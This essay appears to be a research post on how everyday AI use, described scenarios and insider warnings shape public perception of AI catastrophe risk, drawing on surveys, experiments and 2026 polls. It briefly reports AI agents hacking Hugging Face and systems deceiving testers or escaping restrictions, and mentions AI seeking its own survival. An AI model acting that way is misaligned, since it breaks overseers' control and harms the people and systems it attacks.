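Surveys that follow the same people over time can show whether those who start using AI more become less worried, but such surveys are uncommon. Even repeated polls of different people are scarce. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of American attitudes to AI cover only one point in time.

Annenberg's survey is one of the exceptions. 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also answered in February and March 2026. The results seem at first to support the argument. The share of heavy users who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 34% to 29%, while among non-users it rose from 46% to 54%.

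But the groups did not contain the same people in both rounds, because Annenberg sorted respondents by how much they had used AI in the month before each survey. Between the surveys, the share who reported not using AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%, and the share who reported using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. If people who had soured on AI used it less, the remaining heavy users would have seemed more positive and the non-users more negative, even if using AI had changed no one's mind.

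Among the people who answered both times, the share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 percentage points over four months (95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3), so average opinion barely changed. Annenberg has not published a comparison of people whose use had grown with those whose use had not, though its data would allow one. Even that comparison would cover only general attitudes, because Annenberg did not ask about extinction or any other catastrophe.

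A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), comes closer to showing a change within individuals. It followed 114 people for over a year. During the follow-up year, they reported more dependence on AI and less negative attitudes towards it.

Their positive attitudes declined too, from an average of 3.90 to 3.65. People seem to feel less strongly about AI in either direction, which is more like getting used to it than being reassured. The result might be similar for catastrophic risk, since someone who no longer thinks much about AI probably doesn't think much about AI disasters. But everyone in the group lived through the same year of news, and the study had no comparison group whose use stayed the same.

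Other studies have followed narrower groups. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) questioned the same Chinese painters every year about their use of AI and their attitudes to it in creative work. *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025) interviewed 14 American students four times during a semester about AI, their studies and their careers. These studies can show how people's relationship with a tool develops, but none of the four measured perceived catastrophic risk.

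An experiment could fill this gap by offering some infrequent users, chosen at random, a paid subscription and help with using it. After several months, those users and the others would estimate the chance of a disaster caused by the tool they know and the chance of one caused by a much more capable system. Both groups would have heard the same news, so a difference between their estimates would be due to the offer. If the offer lowered only the first estimate, people would be learning about their own tool without applying the lesson to more capable ones.

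Such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in concern from 43% to 38%. If the offer persuaded only half of those who received it to use AI more, the difference would shrink to 2.5 points, and each group would need about 6,000 people. Researchers would also have to find people who still had little experience of AI, and in Annenberg's latest survey only 21% of American adults had gone a month without using it.

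## Do described AI scenarios offset uneventful experience?

People who have never seen AI cause a disaster can still read about one, watch one in a film or hear an expert warn of one. A described scenario offsets uneventful experience only if it raises the risk people perceive and the increase lasts while that experience continues. Most research on messages about AI measures the increase within minutes of the message.

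### What a scenario does to judged probability

Imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A reader who tries and fails to picture an AI takeover might likewise become less worried.

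Naming the parts of a vague risk also raises its judged probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of A is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Here s is support, or how strong the evidence for each description seems. Unpacking a description into named parts usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or barely considered. When Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%.

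Suppose someone's support for "AI will cause a catastrophe" is 1 and their support for "it won't" is 9, so they put the chance at 10%. They then read an article that describes an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids and a loss of control over AI agents. If their support for a catastrophe doubles to 2, their estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If the article also lists ways to prevent these disasters, and their support for "it won't" doubles to 18, their estimate returns to 10%.

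A one-sided scenario can therefore raise perceived risk without providing any evidence. This isn't always a mistake, since the reader may have overlooked a danger. But added detail can also mislead. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters thought a break in US–Soviet relations was over three times as likely when the question also mentioned a Soviet invasion of Poland. This was an error because a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

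### A story without odds

These effects differ from the overweighting found in choices between described gambles, where people see stated probabilities. A typical AI scenario describes an outcome but not its probability, so readers have no such figure to overweight.

In Fox and Tversky's two-stage model, readers of an AI scenario first judge its probability for themselves. If they judged it to be 5%, prospect theory's 1992 formula would give it a decision weight of about 11%. If they dismissed the scenario as impossible, the weight would be zero, however terrible the outcome. The laboratory finding that people overweight described risks therefore doesn't imply that they overweight the risk in an AI scenario.

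Some warnings about AI include a probability of catastrophe. Participants in an experiment can usually trust the odds they are given, but this probability is one person's opinion, and other experts give very different figures.

### Headlines, a talk and short readings

The largest experiments on messages about AI are by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online studies with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

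In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe increased people's fear of it without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against some critics' worry that talk of extinction would distract the public from immediate problems. AlphaGalileo reports the direction of the effect on fear but not its size or duration, so it's unclear how much uneventful experience such headlines could offset.

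Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a much longer message. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

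Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

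| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine people in the top row raised their estimates, each by about 20 points, or roughly one step on the answer scale. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. The fall among experts came from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

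The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusual, because its mean estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development.

The pattern by familiarity has another weakness, because attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the arguments striking might have concluded that they had known little before. That would place people who changed their minds in the top rows, even if prior knowledge made no difference.

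People who work with AI may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. Each read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article.

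Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. But many participants were new to the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Newcomers at Harvard changed their views considerably, but they had chosen to spend an hour on the subject, while Field's participants read for less than five minutes.

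Neither study followed people long enough to show whether a change lasted. Duration matters because warnings are occasional, while many people use AI every day. Suppose a talk raises someone's estimate by 6 points and half of the remaining increase disappears each month. After three months, only 0.75 points are left, and the person has had another 90 uneventful days. The rate of fading is invented, but any lasting offset would require either slow fading or repeated warnings.

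### Warnings during everyday use

Repeating a warning while people use AI might keep them aware of it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that checks each chatbot answer with a second AI model and shows a label below it. A label might warn that the answer sounds too confident or may contain invented facts.

Forty-five Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day installed the tool. During the first week it recorded problems without showing them, and during the second week it showed the labels. Participants' rating of how often chatbots were correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant change. Their overall trust in chatbots barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.20, and their concern about AI-related risks did not rise significantly.

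When asked directly, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. In the first week, they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot in 8.7% of their replies to problematic answers. In the second week, with the warnings in view, they did so in 10.8%. The difference across participants was not statistically significant.

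Two to three weeks after the study, 27 participants said they were warier of chatbot answers or trusted them less. Evidence of lasting effects is rare, but these results were self-reported and the study had no control group. Participants could also earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the labels, which gave them a reason to pay attention that ordinary users would lack.

The labels could also reassure people. More than half of the answers in the second week carried no warning, and one participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". When a tool warns about only some answers, each answer without a warning gives users a new kind of uneventful experience.

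Elangovan and colleagues studied everyday faults, not catastrophes. Their results suggest that people can learn to doubt a particular answer without changing their view of the technology. If so, a warning about one chatbot's mistakes may barely change what people think about future AI systems.

### Extinction or something closer to home

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. It suggests that warnings of extinction might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

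An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. People may also find a message about their children more compelling than a warning about extinction, yet still worry more about extinction after reading the warning than they did before. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure beliefs before and after people read the messages, or whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. Their survey therefore doesn't conflict with the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi,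 in which warnings of catastrophe increased fear of one.

The paper also discusses an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. No one had experienced a full nuclear war, but viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that these memories made the film effective. On this view, a described scenario works best when it resembles something people have experienced, and very little in people's experience resembles an AI takeover.

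### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he had worked there for four months and that his warning drew 142 million views on X. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, who stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that within ten years at over 10%.

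This was a far larger audience than any experiment has had, and several pollsters questioned Americans in the following weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll followed on 30 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

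An earlier figure comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, who describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from before the resignation. The polls asked different questions:

| Source | Date in 2026 | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
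| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The 27% and 63% in the first two rows can't be compared directly, because the June poll covered only registered voters and the two polls used different words. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could call that a moderate or even significant risk without thinking extinction likely. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" and another 20% called the risk "significant". Their combined 37% can't be compared directly with June's 27% either, for the same reasons.

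Quinnipiac repeated one question in the same form. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The warnings had no visible effect on this answer, although people could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

Other events also make it impossible to isolate the warnings' effect. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, so people were hearing about a real incident as well as imagined ones. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, and midterm elections were approaching. YouGov also found that concern about AI ending humanity had risen between polls in 2025, so some of the concern in September may have been part of an older trend.

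Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking of terrorists or governments using AI rather than the rogue systems in the warnings. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The October AP-NORC poll suggests that unease was still widespread a month after the resignation. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But without the same question from August, we can't tell whether concern had changed.

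In November, Roser (2026) compared five differently worded surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. More people were negative than positive about AI in all of them, but the Pew survey dates from June. No pollster seems to have repeated the extinction questions from September. Young drivers' caution after a severe crash began to fade after about two months, so a repeat in November or December would have been especially informative.

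### What insiders see and the public hears

Axios contrasts two people to explain why the warnings caused so much confusion. A typical manager uses AI to search for information and improve emails, and finds it helpful but unremarkable. A data scientist at Anthropic works with rapidly improving systems all day, then discusses their dangers with colleagues on nights and weekends. AI companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance.

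The manager can therefore learn about the scientist's experience only from a description, much as parents can only read about vaccine side effects that a doctor knows from practice. But the doctor's experience is mostly reassuring, while the scientist is warning of danger.

Neither the manager nor the scientist has seen an AI catastrophe, but the scientist may have seen systems deceive a tester or escape a restriction. In the sample-of-N model, people judge AI by recalling a few past episodes. A scientist who had seen such an incident would sometimes recall it, while the manager would recall a routine email. More experience should therefore make people less worried only if that experience is reassuring.

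Long experience with AI doesn't always lead to alarm, however. Field asked experts how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The survey had at most about ten safety researchers, but the difference is large. People who already worry about AI may choose to work on safety, and then spend time with others who share that worry. An alarmed insider may therefore be repeating a group's views as well as describing personal experience.

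The public has to decide how much weight to give an employee who resigns to warn about AI. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, which makes marketing a less plausible motive, but the employee could be sincere and still be wrong.

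Suppose a manager puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 1% and hears an insider put it at 10%. If the manager gives the two figures equal weight, the new estimate is 5.5%. If the manager suspects a sales pitch and gives the insider's figure a weight of only 10%, the estimate rises to just 1.9%. How much a description offsets uneventful experience could therefore depend on how much the listener trusts its source.

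### From concern to action

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

There are explanations other than the one in the survey's title, that these voters "don't care". They may think that extinction is far off, that politicians can't prevent it or that paying the rent is more urgent. Some may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking about it much, so that opinion needn't affect their vote.

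After the September warnings, many Americans supported restrictions. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards. These figures measure what people would accept from companies and governments, not what they did themselves.

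Within two days of Coxon's resignation, according to Axios, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly supports competing with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". But Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed Washington before the resignation.

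Internet searches are a limited measure of public behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports linked chatbots to suicides. This fits the idea that people respond more to harms that have happened to someone like them, although worried people might search for other phrases or not search at all.

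How closely people supervise AI agents would be a better test of whether they took the warnings seriously than how much they use AI. Even a very worried user could reasonably keep using a chatbot, because one person quitting hardly changes the chance of human extinction. An agent's mistakes, however, can harm its own user. Anthropic could check whether individual users let Claude Code act without permission less often after 8 September than before, and how soon they returned to their old settings.
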